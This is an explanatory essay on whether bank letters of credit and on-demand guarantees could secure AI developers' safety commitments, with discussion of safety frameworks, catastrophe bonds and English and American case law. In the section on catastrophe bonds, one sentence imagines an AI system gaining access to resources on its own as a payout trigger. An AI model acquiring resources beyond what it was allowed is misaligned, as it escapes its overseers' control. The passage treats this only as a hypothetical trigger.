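# Letters of Credit and On-Demand Guarantees as Models for AI Safety Bonds

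## What are AI safety bonds and document-triggered guarantees?

An AI safety bond is money that an AI developer stands to lose if it breaks a stated safety commitment. Builders, exporters and mine operators have long backed their promises with money in a similar way, often through a bank. A builder's customer, for example, wants to be sure of getting cash if the builder abandons the job, without first having to win a lawsuit. The bank therefore promises to pay when it receives certain documents, such as a signed letter from the customer stating that the builder has abandoned the job. The bank pays if the documents are in order, even if nobody has proved that what they say is true.

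Letters of credit and on-demand guarantees are the main promises to pay against documents. They might suit AI safety, where a breach can be hard to prove and a court might take years to decide whether one occurred. But a bank that pays based on documents alone will sometimes pay when they are wrong.

### What developers promise, and how long the promise lasts

Most of the commitments that a bond might secure appear in safety frameworks, which are developers' published accounts of how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as help with building biological weapons. Usually, the developer commits to putting certain safeguards in place if tests show that a model has reached some level of dangerous capability. In stronger versions, it also commits to stopping work until those safeguards are in place.

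*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the grades measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. For a bond, though, the wording matters more than the grades. Companies tend to hedge their largest decisions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Such vague wording makes it hard to tell when a developer has broken a promise, and therefore hard to attach money to it.

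Even when a promise is clear, the company that made it can withdraw it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that pledge.

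Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also explained that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and that the science of testing models could not settle whether a given model had crossed one. The company kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also kept a narrower promise to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it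 no longer believes it has a significant lead.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old pledge always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy widened it to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not have kept. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that Anthropic was right to be candid but says it broke promises people had relied on and made later trust harder to build.

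Whether a bond would have held Anthropic to its original policy depends on what the bond secured. Anthropic revised the policy before the situation it feared had arisen, following the policy's own procedure, under which the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose a change and the board approves it. A bond payable if the developer trained a dangerous model without safeguards would therefore have paid nothing in February 2026, while one payable if the developer weakened its policy would have paid out, with the new text as proof. The developer would have had to agree to the second bond in advance, knowing that it might later consider the original promise a mistake.

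Anthropic's reasoning also suggests which promises are worth securing. A developer that thinks a unilateral pause makes the world less safe will not want to stake money on one. It has less reason to refuse a bond on something it can do regardless of what its competitors do, such as publishing a report on time. Williams and Freund argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have brought costly safeguards or a pause. Adding a financial penalty to the same threshold would strengthen that reason.

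The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records four more revisions between April and July 2026. A developer can also do more than it promised. On 30 November Anthropic said that it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called its latest voluntary measures "steps which we hope to formalize over time". Until it formalizes them, outsiders depend on the company's continued goodwill, with little money at stake beyond the fines in a few new laws (at most $1 million per violation in California), a gap that a safety bond might fill.

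### A bank promises $100 million

Suppose a developer signs a contract with a safety trust, an independent body that funds safety research. The developer promises to keep specified safeguards running on its most capable model for two years and to let an outside auditor check them. The trust wants $100 million as security for the promise.

The developer goes to its bank, which examines the developer's finances much as it would for a loan, charges a fee and perhaps takes collateral. The bank then promises in writing to pay the trust up to $100 million if, by a stated date, the trust presents a signed demand and a signed statement of how the developer broke its obligation. Under the banking rules, the developer is the applicant, the bank is the issuer (or "guarantor" in the rules on demand guarantees) and the trust is the beneficiary. The contract between the developer and the trust is the underlying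 agreement, and the trust's signed account of the breach is the supporting statement. The parties may also require another document, such as a certificate from the auditor. The trigger document is the one that entitles the trust to payment when presented.

Suppose the auditor reports nine months later that the safeguards were off. The trust sends its documents to the bank, which checks them against the text of its promise and pays. Disputes under the underlying agreement do not affect the bank's duty to pay, a rule lawyers call the independence principle. The bank then recovers the $100 million from the developer, which agreed at the start to reimburse it. If the developer believes the safeguards were running all along, it can try to recover the money from the trust, but the trust holds the money during the dispute, which may last years.

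So the developer bears the loss, and the bank bears the risk that the developer cannot repay it. An insurer, by contrast, ordinarily absorbs the cost of a claim and spreads it over many customers' premiums. If a bond is to make a developer more careful, it matters a good deal that the developer ultimately pays.

The bank's promise is also narrow. *The URDG and the ISDGP in a nutshell*, published by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), the business association that publishes the main international rulebooks, sets out the limits for demand guarantees. The guarantor must promise money rather than some other kind of performance, so a bank could not promise to switch the safeguards back on. It must also promise a specified sum or a maximum, rather than a sum based on the beneficiary's loss. This second limit suits a safety commitment rather well, because it is hard to put a figure on the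 harm done when a developer runs a model for a month without safeguards and nothing goes wrong.

The $100 million figure is only illustrative. For scale, Anthropic raised $81 billion, roughly 800 times as much, when it listed its shares in November 2026.

### Four instruments and what the payee must show

The trust could ask for its security in several legal forms, which differ mainly in what the payee has to show to be paid.

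| Instrument | When the parties expect payment | What the payee must show | ICC rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial letter of credit | In the normal course of a sale | Documents showing performance, such as an invoice and a shipping document | UCP 600, the Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits |
| Standby letter of credit | Only if the applicant defaults | The documents that the credit names, typically a demand and a statement of default | ISP98, the International Standby Practices |
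| On-demand guarantee | Only if the applicant defaults | A signed demand, a supporting statement and any other document that the guarantee names | URDG 758, the Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees |
| Surety bond | Only if the applicant defaults | That the default in fact happened | Uniform Rules for Contract Bonds |

A commercial letter of credit is a way of paying for goods. The exporter ships the cargo, hands over the documents and collects from the buyer's bank. A standby letter of credit instead pays the beneficiary when something has gone wrong. An on-demand guarantee does nearly the same job, and the difference is largely one of banking tradition. American banks grew used to the standby, while banks in much of the rest of the world grew used to the guarantee.

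The ICC explains that its demand-guarantee rules cover any undertaking that meets their conditions, one of which is that the undertaking refers to the rules. The parties may call it a guarantee, a bond or a letter of credit, and the issuer may be a bank, an insurance company or someone else. Some parties use a demand guarantee instead of a letter of credit because it is cheaper, as the guarantor is only the second source of payment, after the party that owes the money.

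The main alternative is a surety bond. A surety, often an insurance company, also promises to answer for someone else's default, but it normally pays only once somebody has established the default. In the example, the trust would have to convince the surety, or failing that a court, that the safeguards were off and that this broke the contract. That may be quick for a missed construction deadline, but it could take years of expert evidence for a promise to have "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". In return, the surety bond protects the developer from a false accusation before any money is paid, whereas an on-demand guarantee protects it only afterwards. The choice between the two therefore depends on who should bear the cost of a mistake while the facts are in dispute.

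The ICC warns parties not to exclude or rewrite the central articles of its demand-guarantee rules, because a court might then conclude that they had made a suretyship instead. A developer and a trust that tried to soften an on-demand guarantee, for example by letting the bank weigh the developer's account of events, could unintentionally end up with this slower instrument.

The ICC's rulebooks are contract terms, not law, so they generally apply only if the text of the guarantee or credit refers to them. A sentence in the underlying agreement saying that the guarantee will follow URDG 758 does not make those rules apply if the guarantee itself does not mention them. In the United States, letters of credit, including standbys, are also governed by Article 5 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have enacted as statute.

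### Published proposals for AI bonds

Several writers have proposed bonds for AI, but by "bond" they mostly mean a security that investors buy. Their model is the catastrophe bond, which insurers use to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to capital markets.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a version for AI developers. The developer creates a separate legal entity, which holds investors' money as collateral, and pays the investors a coupon each year. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the collateral covers the losses, and the investors lose that money. Otherwise, the developer has in effect paid an insurance premium.

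The proposal considers several possible triggers without choosing one. Damages awarded by a court would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access on its own to resources above some limit, would release the money quickly, if someone could specify in advance which events reliably indicate a catastrophe. Using total AI-related losses across the industry avoids arguments over whose model was to blame but spreads the cost of one company's carelessness over all of them. The proposal also suggests a combination in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it.

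The pressure on the developer to behave well comes through the price. The coupon would include a surcharge tied to an independent index of each company's safety practices, so that safer companies paid less. The proposal assumes an expected annual loss of 2% of the collateral and adds four to six times that figure to compensate investors for the uncertainty. This gives a coupon of

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

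If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of collateral. The inputs are the proposal's own estimates, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

Unlike the bank's promise to the safety trust, the catastrophe bond compensates people for harm and penalizes a developer's broken promise only indirectly. At those rates, $100 million of cover would cost a developer $10 million to $14 million a year, and investors would lose the $100 million after a catastrophe. If a developer dropped a safeguard and no catastrophe followed, it would lose only whatever the index later added to its coupon.

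In a related instrument, the AI risk bond, the developer chooses the event that triggers a payout and must write it into the bond before selling it. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management and the credibility of the trigger, and investors would ask for a higher return where either looked weak. If safe assets return *r* and investors see a probability *p* of losing everything, even those indifferent to risk need a return of *r*/(1 − *p*), which rises with *p*. The trigger could refer to the developer's own safety policy, for example a documented departure from it that leads to harm. Investors would still pay the victims, and a departure that harmed nobody would normally not trigger a payout.

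Fine-insured bounties, a law enforcement scheme associated with the economist Robin Hanson, come closer to punishing the breach itself. The law sets a fine for an offence and pays it as a bounty to whoever proves that the offence took place. Everyone who might commit the offence must carry enough insurance to cover the fine. In AI, an employee or competitor who proved that a developer had trained a model without the required safeguards would collect the fine from the developer's insurer, even if no harm had occurred. The insurer therefore has a reason to monitor the developer and to charge it more if it looks careless. But the bounty hunter must prove the offence, which, as with a surety bond, is difficult when the facts are technical and the developer controls the evidence.

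An on-demand guarantee would serve the same purpose as the bounty, because it can pay when a developer breaks a promise even if no harm results, but it would not require proof before payment. No published proposal appears to use a letter of credit or a demand guarantee for an AI developer's safety commitments. The $100 million example is therefore an inference from the banking rules, which bankers and lawyers wrote for cargoes and building contracts.

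## Why does the bank pay without investigating the breach?

The bank in the $100 million example must pay when the documents are in order, even if the developer objects and has done nothing wrong. The payment involves three separate relationships, and only the one between the developer and the trust concerns whether the safeguards were running.

### Three relationships and one demand

The underlying agreement between the developer and the trust need not be a contract. Statutes require some professionals, notably in finance and real estate, to provide guarantees covering their duties to clients or regulators. The demand-guarantee rules fit these guarantees too, according to the ICC's *URDG 758*, a commentary on those rules. A law that required AI developers to post security could presumably use the same instrument.

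A separate contract between the developer and the bank covers the fee and the duty to reimburse. Under the ICC's *Uniform Rules for Demand Guarantees* (2010), or URDG 758, that duty falls on the "instructing party", which may be someone other than the applicant. A parent company could therefore reimburse the bank on behalf of a subsidiary that made the safety promise.

The bank's only agreement with the trust is the guarantee. *A Primer to Drafting and Reviewing Letters of Credit* describes the resulting conflict, in which the beneficiary wants payment no matter what, the applicant wants to reimburse the bank only if the beneficiary had a right to the money, and the bank is caught between them. The bank avoids taking sides by looking only at the documents.

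When the trust delivers its demand and the other required papers, the bank has to tell the developer about the demand without delay. The rules give the developer no right to object at this stage, although it can ask a court to stop the payment if it has clear evidence of fraud. Otherwise, the notice mainly gives the developer time to find the cash.

By the following Monday, five business days later, the bank must decide whether the papers match the guarantee. If they do, it pays. It also sends the developer copies of the papers, but the developer may not delay reimbursement until they arrive. For letters of credit, Article 5 of the *U.C.C* (1995), the American Uniform Commercial Code, gives the issuer up to seven business days to decide and entitles it to reimbursement by the day it pays. A developer with a $100 million standby might have little more than a week to come up with the money,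 unless it had agreed other terms with its bank.

The developer must reimburse the bank even if the auditor later admits a mistake. Under URDG 758, a bank that acts in good faith is not responsible for the accuracy or genuineness of the documents, or for the honesty of the people who wrote them.

### What the independence principle covers

Article 5 of URDG 758 makes a guarantee independent of the underlying relationship, with which the guarantor is "in no way concerned". The guarantee may name the contract it secures, and usually should, but it remains independent of that contract. Under Article 6, guarantors deal with documents, not with the goods, services or performance that the documents describe. Articles 4 and 5 of the ICC's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007) contain nearly identical rules for letters of credit. In American law, section 5-103(d) of the *U.C.C.*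 makes the issuer's duty to the beneficiary independent of the performance, and even the existence, of the contract behind the credit.

The bank's promise to pay the trust is also independent of the bank's contract with the developer. If the developer ran out of money before the demand arrived, the bank would still have to pay the trust and then recover what it could from the developer. Under Article 5, the bank can raise only defences that arise from its own relationship with the trust.

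The letter-of-credit rules tell banks to discourage applicants from including copies of the underlying contract in the credit. A developer might want to attach its safety framework so that anyone handling a demand could read the promise in context. But a bank clerk who had the whole framework might start to wonder whether the developer had really broken it, a question the bank is not supposed to consider.

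### Greenhouses for Libya

*Edward Owen Engineering Ltd v Barclays Bank International Ltd* (1978), a Court of Appeal decision, shows how far the principle goes. In November 1976, Edward Owen Engineering, a Hampshire firm, agreed to supply and install two hectares of greenhouses for a Libyan state enterprise for £502,030. Each side wanted security, so the buyers were to open a confirmed letter of credit for the price, meaning a second bank would add its own promise to pay. The supplier was to provide a performance guarantee for 10% of the price, or £50,203.

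The guarantee was a chain of promises. Umma Bank, a Libyan state bank, promised to pay the buyers on their first demand. Barclays promised to pay Umma Bank, and Edward Owen promised to pay Barclays, agreeing to treat any payment by Barclays as "conclusive evidence" that Barclays had been liable to make it. Before issuing its own guarantee, Umma Bank asked Barclays by telex to confirm that it would pay on first demand. Barclays replied the same day that its guarantee was "payable on demand without proof or conditions".

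Edward Owen received the buyers' letter of credit in January 1977. No bank had confirmed it, and it allowed payment only when the buyers authorized it, so it was almost worthless as security. Edward Owen asked the buyers to correct it and sent an employee to Libya to press them, without success. In March, Edward Owen wrote to the buyers that its guarantee had no effect because the letter of credit was not operative. In May, Umma Bank told Barclays that the buyers wanted the £50,203.

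Edward Owen, the supplier, won a temporary injunction to stop Barclays from paying. Barclays challenged the injunction and had it lifted, and Edward Owen appealed. The supplier's barrister argued that the word "guarantee" implies a default. Nobody had suggested that the supplier was in default, and the barrister said that both the buyers and Umma Bank knew it was not, so their demands could not be honest.

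All three judges ruled for Barclays. Lord Denning accepted that, on the facts then known, only the buyers appeared to be in default. Barclays still had to pay because it had promised to pay on demand and Umma Bank had made a demand. He likened performance guarantees to promissory notes, which are written promises to pay. Lord Justice Geoffrey Lane drew the same comparison from the wording of the two telexes and concluded that, whatever the banks called it, the document was not a guarantee.

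Lord Justice Browne emphasized how little the court knew. One clause described the letter of credit as "confirmable" at the buyers' request, which might have meant that the buyers never had to provide a confirmed one. Libyan law governed the contract, and the court had no evidence of what that law required. The buyers might therefore have had an honest case. The judges agreed that Edward Owen had not come close to proving the clear fraud that would have excused the bank from paying.

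That left the supplier, Edward Owen, to sue the buyers. The contract required disputes to go to the Libyan courts, and Edward Owen argued that in practice it could not get a visa to bring a claim there. Lord Denning offered only to consider an application to sue the buyers in England.

He acknowledged that the ruling let a customer claim the money for a trivial breach, on an unsupported allegation, or when there had been no breach at all. The guarantee would then amount to a 10% discount on the contract, and he thought a wise supplier would allow for this when quoting its price. Lane agreed that the result might be harsh, but said that the supplier should have refused the terms or charged more.

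An AI developer could not easily follow this advice. The trust pays it nothing for the safety promise, so it has no price to raise. If it feared a wrongful demand, it would have to refuse the guarantee, offer a smaller one, or insist on a trigger document that the trust could not write itself. It would have more protection than Edward Owen, though, because URDG 758 requires a supporting statement unless the parties exclude it, whereas the Libyan buyers never had to say what the supplier had done wrong. The ICC also regards a demand as an abuse if the person making it does not honestly believe that the applicant is in breach. A signed statement commits the trust to a particular accusation, which the developer can later answer in court, although it will not stop an honest mistake.

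### Why courts and banks accept this result

Trans-Lex's *Autonomy and strict compliance of letters of credit and bank guarantees*, a commentary on international commercial law, describes the main purpose of these instruments as giving the beneficiary "the equivalent of cash in hand". If a bank could hold the money until the dispute was resolved, the beneficiary would have a second party to argue with instead of prompt payment. In *Edward Owen*, Lord Denning adopted an earlier judge's warning that trust in international commerce would suffer if courts interfered with banks' promises.

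Banks are also badly placed to judge whether a customer has met its obligations. A banker in London had no good way to tell whether a supplier had done so on a greenhouse project near Benghazi, and a court that blocked payment until the facts were clear would in effect have made the bank investigate them. Judging an AI developer would be harder, because the bank would need people who could test a model and access to the developer's internal records. It would also be judging a dispute between its own customer and a trust, which would have good reason to doubt a verdict in the customer's favor.

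Someone also has to hold the money while the parties argue, and a guarantee lets them choose who in advance. The First Circuit's *Itek Corporation v. First National Bank of Boston* (1984), a decision of an American appeals court, concerned a company that had agreed to make optical equipment for Iran's War Ministry. Judge Breyer explained that parties use a letter of credit so that their disputes move toward resolution "with money in the beneficiary's pocket". A court that examined the rights and wrongs before payment would take away the advantage for which the beneficiary had bargained. (The court nevertheless blocked payment in that case, because it found the demand fraudulent.)

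This last argument is strongest when both sides agreed freely. A developer that volunteers a guarantee has chosen to go without the money during a dispute. If a law required the guarantee, the developer would not have bargained for that risk, and lawmakers would need a separate reason for making it bear the cost of mistakes. They could argue, for example, that the developer knows far more about its models than outsiders do.

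A demand guarantee probably also costs the developer more than a suretyship. The ICC describes a suretyship as significantly less risky for a bank, and this difference in risk affects how much capital the bank must hold. The developer is likely to pay for some of that capital through its fee.

### Getting the money back

English law corrects wrong payments afterwards, in what judges call an accounting between the parties. The leading example is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Cargill International SA v Bangladesh Sugar & Food Industries Corporation* (1997). A Bangladeshi state corporation bought 12,500 tonnes of sugar from the trading company Cargill, which provided a performance bond of $526,273.15, or 10% of the contract value. The contract required the sugar to arrive before 15 September 1994 on a ship no more than 20 years old. The buyer complained that the ship was too old and had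 not arrived until 21 September. Cargill blamed the buyer for the breaches and said the buyer had lost nothing anyway, because the market price of sugar had fallen.

The parties asked the court to assume that Cargill was in breach and to decide what followed. The trial judge, Mr Justice Morison, held that the buyer could demand the full bond even if it had lost nothing, but could keep only as much as it had lost. The buyer appealed, relying on a clause that made the bond "liable to be forfeited". The appeal judges took the clause to mean only that the buyer could collect from the bank. To let the buyer keep more than its loss, the contract would have needed much clearer wording.

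Lord Justice Potter reasoned that a bond already gives the buyer money from a solvent bank, on demand and without proof of damage. Requiring the buyer to return anything above its actual loss keeps the bargain fair. A buyer whose loss exceeds the bond can sue for the rest. Potter had taken the same view earlier that year in *Comdel Commodities Limited v Siporex Trade S a*, where he explained that a bond guarantees performance and is not an advance estimate of damages.

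A more recent case shows an applicant recovering part of a payment. The oil trader Glencore sold a Serbian company, NIS, some oil that turned out to be contaminated, and the two could not agree on the cost of storing it. NIS demanded payment under a bond, and Citibank paid it $2.094 million. As Gateley's *What happens if there is an overpayment on a performance bond* (2024) recounts, the court later found that Glencore had owed only $1.062 million, so NIS had to return

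$2.094 million − $1.062 million = $1.032 million.

The money went to Glencore, although Citibank had made the original payment. Both sides accepted that NIS would have to return any excess and disagreed only about the amount.

It is less clear what an applicant must prove. In *Cargill*, Potter put the "onus of challenge and recovery" on the seller, which means at least that the seller must start the case. Lord Justice Staughton said that the buyer could keep only as much of the money as it could establish it had lost through a breach of contract, which suggests that the beneficiary must justify whatever it keeps. Because the court assumed that Cargill had broken the contract, neither judge had to decide who would prove a disputed breach. A cautious developer would expect to bring the claim and show how much the bank had paid. It would also want evidence that the safeguards were running, or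 that the trust had lost less than $100 million.

A safety bond could fail in its purpose if the trust lost less than the full sum. Suppose the developer switched off its safeguards for a month and nobody came to harm. The trust would have lost little or nothing, so under the ordinary English rule it might have to return nearly all of the $100 million, even after a proven breach. A demand guarantee pays a stated sum whatever the loss, but the later accounting limits what the trust can keep to what it lost. The developer would be without its money only for a while, which is a much weaker threat than losing it.

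To prevent this, the underlying agreement would have to state clearly that the trust keeps the money after a proven breach, whether or not it suffered a loss. Such a clause might violate the rule against contractual penalties. Morison said he would have treated a right to keep the money without any loss as a penalty, while Potter left the question open. English courts have since become more willing to enforce such terms if the payee has a legitimate interest in performance, and preventing dangerous conduct might well count as one. The drafters would still need advice on the law governing the agreement.

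A right to repayment is also worth only as much as the trust can pay. If the trust had already given the $100 million to researchers, the developer could win its case and recover very little. The law firm Gateley raises a related problem for issuers, which may pay out too much and then find that the applicant is insolvent. It recommends that the bond include a right to recover any overpayment directly from the beneficiary. A developer could seek similar protection by requiring the trust to hold the money until the deadline for challenging the demand had passed.

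### Who would have to sue

A surety normally owes no more than its customer does, and it can raise the customer's defences. If Barclays had been Edward Owen's surety, it could have replied that the buyers had never opened the promised letter of credit, and might have paid nothing.

In the AI example, the developer might say that the contract allowed it to turn the safeguards off during testing, or that the auditor had examined the wrong version of the model. A surety could raise either defence before paying, but a bank that had given a demand guarantee could not, so the developer would have to raise them with the trust after the bank had paid.

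The wording of a guarantee can turn it into a suretyship by accident. The ICC treats phrases such as "without proof of default or loss" as signs of a demand guarantee, and warns against promising payment on first demand and then asking for evidence of default. The guarantee can safely require a certificate from the auditor stating that the safeguards were off, because the bank only has to check that it has received the certificate. If the guarantee instead required the trust to prove this, a court might well treat it as a suretyship.

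Without a demand guarantee, the trust would have to sue and prove the breach while the developer kept the money. With one, the developer would have to sue, and the delay alone could be expensive. If the developer could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money, a case lasting three years would cost it

$100 million × (1.05³ − 1) ≈ $15.8 million,

unless the court awarded interest. Without the guarantee, the trust would bear a similar cost while it waited for a judgment.

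The change might matter even more for the evidence. The developer holds most of the records that would show whether the safeguards were running, such as system logs and internal messages. A trust that had to sue would need to get these from an unwilling developer, whereas a developer trying to recover its $100 million would have a strong reason to produce them itself, at least if they supported its case.

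## How closely must the documents match the guarantee?

The banking rules set standards between two extremes for how closely documents must match the guarantee, though courts have not always applied them in the same way. The $100 million guarantee would be worth little to the trust if a bank could refuse payment over a misspelled name, but if the bank had to accept any letter of complaint, the developer would in effect be securing promises it never made.

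### What the bank checks

Suppose the guarantee is subject to the ICC's rules, URDG 758, and requires a demand, a supporting statement and a certificate from a named auditor. The documents go to an examiner in the bank's guarantee department, who may know nothing about AI. Under the rules, the examiner decides from the documents alone whether they comply on their face, that is, whether they appear to be what the guarantee requires.

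Some of the checks are formal. The documents must reach the right office before the guarantee expires and must identify the guarantee, for instance by its reference number. The trust must sign its demand and write it in the language of the guarantee, although the auditor may use any language. No document may be dated later than the day the trust presents it.

The demand also fails if it exceeds the amount available, or if the required documents show amounts that total less than the sum demanded. For example, if the trust demanded $100 million and its supporting statement put the harm at $3 million, the bank could reject the demand, even though the guarantee is for a stated sum whatever the loss. The trust would do better to leave the amount of harm out of its statement.

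The examiner then compares the contents. Data in one paper must not conflict with data in the others or in the guarantee, though it need not be identical. "Example AI Inc." does not conflict with "Example AI Incorporated", but a certificate about a different model conflicts with the guarantee. The right outcome is less clear if the guarantee uses a model's public name and the auditor uses the developer's internal code name. Anyone at the developer would know that both names refer to the same model, but the examiner has only the papers and could reasonably refuse them.

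Gaps in the guarantee tend to favor the trust. If the guarantee requires "an audit certificate" without naming an issuer or specifying its contents, the examiner must accept any document that appears to serve that purpose. The examiner also disregards documents that the guarantee does not require, so the bank would ignore a letter from the developer denying the breach if the trust enclosed one.

In 2021 the ICC approved a companion guide to banks' standard practice under these rules. According to a law firm's summary, Hannaford Turner's *International Standard Demand Guarantee Practice For URDG 758* (2022), the guide confirms that a demand need not match the guarantee word for word unless the guarantee quotes particular words or attaches a form, which the beneficiary must then reproduce. The guide also discourages terms that require the applicant to approve or countersign a document. A developer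 with such a right over the auditor's certificate could block payment by refusing to sign.

### The deadline and the notice

American law uses stricter language than the ICC's rules and allows the bank a little more time.

| | URDG 758 (demand guarantees) | UCP 600 (letters of credit) | U.C.C. Article 5 (American letters of credit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How closely the papers must match | Data need not be identical but must not conflict | Nearly the same words, read with international standard banking practice | Papers must appear on their face strictly to comply, as judged by banks' standard practice |
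| Longest time to decide | Five business days after the day of presentation | Five banking days after the day of presentation | A reasonable time, and at most seven business days after the day of receipt |
| Defects that the bank fails to notify in time | The bank can no longer rely on them | The bank can no longer rely on them | The bank can no longer rely on them, except for fraud, forgery or expiry |

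Article 14 of UCP 600, on examining documents, differs from the demand-guarantee rules mainly because it was written for shipments of goods. For example, a seller must present original shipping documents within 21 days of shipment, and documents other than the invoice may describe the goods in general terms. A safety bond involves no shipment, so these provisions would not apply.

The American standard is called strict compliance. Gillette (2000), in *Letters of Credit as Signals*, contrasted it with the previous edition of the UCP, which measured compliance by international banking practice and so arguably left more room for small deviations. He believed that banks were largely responsible for the stricter wording in the American statute, because a precise test saves them from having to learn their customers' business. But the two standards may be closer than their wording suggests, because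 the U.C.C. also measures strict compliance by what banks ordinarily do, and a court decides what that practice is if the parties disagree.

Under URDG 758, a bank that finds a defect in a demand can reject the demand or ask the developer to waive the defect. Asking does not extend the five days, and the bank may refuse to pay even if the developer agrees. Under the American statute, the bank must refuse defective documents unless it has agreed otherwise with the applicant.

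To reject a demand under URDG 758, the bank must send the trust a single notice listing every discrepancy. If it objects only that the supporting statement is unsigned, and later notices that the certificate names the wrong model, it cannot send a second notice. Hannaford Turner explains that if the trust signs the statement and presents everything again before the guarantee expires, the bank cannot object to the unchanged certificate, which it had already accepted. A trust that presents its documents on the last day cannot correct them and present them again, because the bank's notice will arrive after expiry.

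These rules penalize a bank that stays silent, but a bank also takes a risk if it pays too readily. Under the *U.C.C.*, a bank that overlooks a visible defect in the documents generally cannot recover the money from the beneficiary. The applicant may also refuse to reimburse the bank, whose right to reimbursement covers only payments that the statute permitted or required. Gillette argued that banks therefore have a reason to call a doubtful document defective and let the applicant decide. Unlike most beneficiaries, the applicant brings the bank repeat business. Mann, whose work Gillette was discussing, thought instead that bankers would avoid looking too fussy because they want people to trust their letters of credit. An AI developer with billions of dollars on deposit would be a valuable customer, so a trust might prefer a bank that does little other business with the developer.

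### Why buyers overlook defects

Mann (2000), in *The Role of Letters of Credit in Payment Transactions*, used bank files to check the textbook assumption that sellers present the right documents and get paid. In the summer of 1999 he visited five banks in the United States and recorded 100 transactions at each. The bank's client was the buyer in half of them and the seller in the other half. He noted whether the documents complied, what was wrong if they did not, and how the parties responded. He also interviewed ten bankers, five of them at other banks.

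Only 27% of the presentations complied. That leaves about

500 × (1 − 0.27) = 365

with at least one discrepancy. Yet in all but one of those cases, the buyer waived the defects and paid in full.

Mann relied on the banks' own records of what was defective, and the banks may have made mistakes. Such mistakes matter less for his purpose, which was to learn how people react when a bank tells them that the papers are wrong. The sample covers ordinary trade credits at five American sites in one summer, so the exact percentage may not hold elsewhere. Bergami, who surveyed and interviewed Australian exporters, banks and service providers, put the discrepancy rate at only about 26%. Discrepancies were still a problem in 2022, however. In response to questions about the fees that banks charge for defective papers, ICC's *Reducing discrepancy rates* (2022) advised banks to focus on education and practical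 ways of lowering the rate.

Most of the defects Mann found had little to do with the goods. Gillette notes that incorrect shipments made up 4% of the discrepancies and partial shipments 2%. A buyer whose cargo was on its way had little reason to care about a late or missing form.

The buyer also usually owed the price anyway. In *Reconciling the Old Theory and the New Evidence*, Corré (2000) reasons that a buyer who refuses a waiver is usually refusing to pay for the goods. The seller can often correct the documents and present them again. If it cannot, it may sue under the sales contract, stop dealing with the buyer or warn others in the trade. Corré expects the buyer to waive the defects when the likely legal and reputational harm from refusing outweighs the benefit of keeping the money.

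His account can be turned into a simple inequality. Let *P* be the payment, *q* the chance that the beneficiary would eventually win the same sum in court, and *R* the cost to the applicant's reputation and future business. If the beneficiary cannot correct its papers in time, and legal fees and interest are left aside, the applicant does better to waive when

*qP* + *R* > *P*, or equivalently *R* > (1 − *q*)*P*.

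For a buyer who has received the right goods, *q* is close to 1, so even a modest concern for its reputation is enough. Now suppose that the developer in the $100 million example thinks the trust has a 50% chance of proving that the safeguards were off. It should then waive a defect only if refusing would cost it more than

(1 − 0.5) × $100 million = $50 million

in reputation and future business. If the developer is sure that it kept its promise, *q* is close to zero and almost nothing would persuade it to waive.

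A developer that escaped a public safety commitment because the auditor wrote the wrong date would probably harm its reputation, and regulators might notice. But the developer gets nothing in return for paying, whereas the importer gets its cargo. It may also expect no further dealings with the trust. Corré predicts that parties will insist on strict terms more often when a relationship has little future value, and that the other side will then take more care to comply.

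Katz (2000), in *Informality as a Bilateral Assurance Mechanism*, points out that a commercial letter of credit protects both the seller, who worries about payment, and the buyer, who worries about the goods. One alternative he lists is a bond that a party forfeits if it misbehaves. A safety guarantee is closer to that bond than to a commercial letter of credit, so Mann's single unwaived case in about 365 is weak evidence of how often a developer would object. The trust would be wiser to treat the 73% discrepancy rate as a warning and assume that the developer will waive nothing.

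### Describing the right breach

The supporting statement is the document a developer and a trust are most likely to argue over. Chivizhe (2022), a South African legal scholar, compared how the main sets of rules and several courts treat these statements. Under URDG 758, the trust must state in what respect the developer is in breach, for example that the developer turned off its filter for biological-weapons questions on 3 March. The rules set no minimum or maximum level of detail, so a single sentence will often be enough. The trust can choose its own words unless the guarantee prescribes them.

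A standby letter of credit under ISP98 can give the developer less information. ISP98 requires an explanatory statement only if the standby does. If the standby requires a statement without specifying its contents, the trust can write that payment is due because an event described in the standby has occurred, then sign and date it. A developer that wants to know what it is accused of should therefore ask for a standby that requires a more detailed statement.

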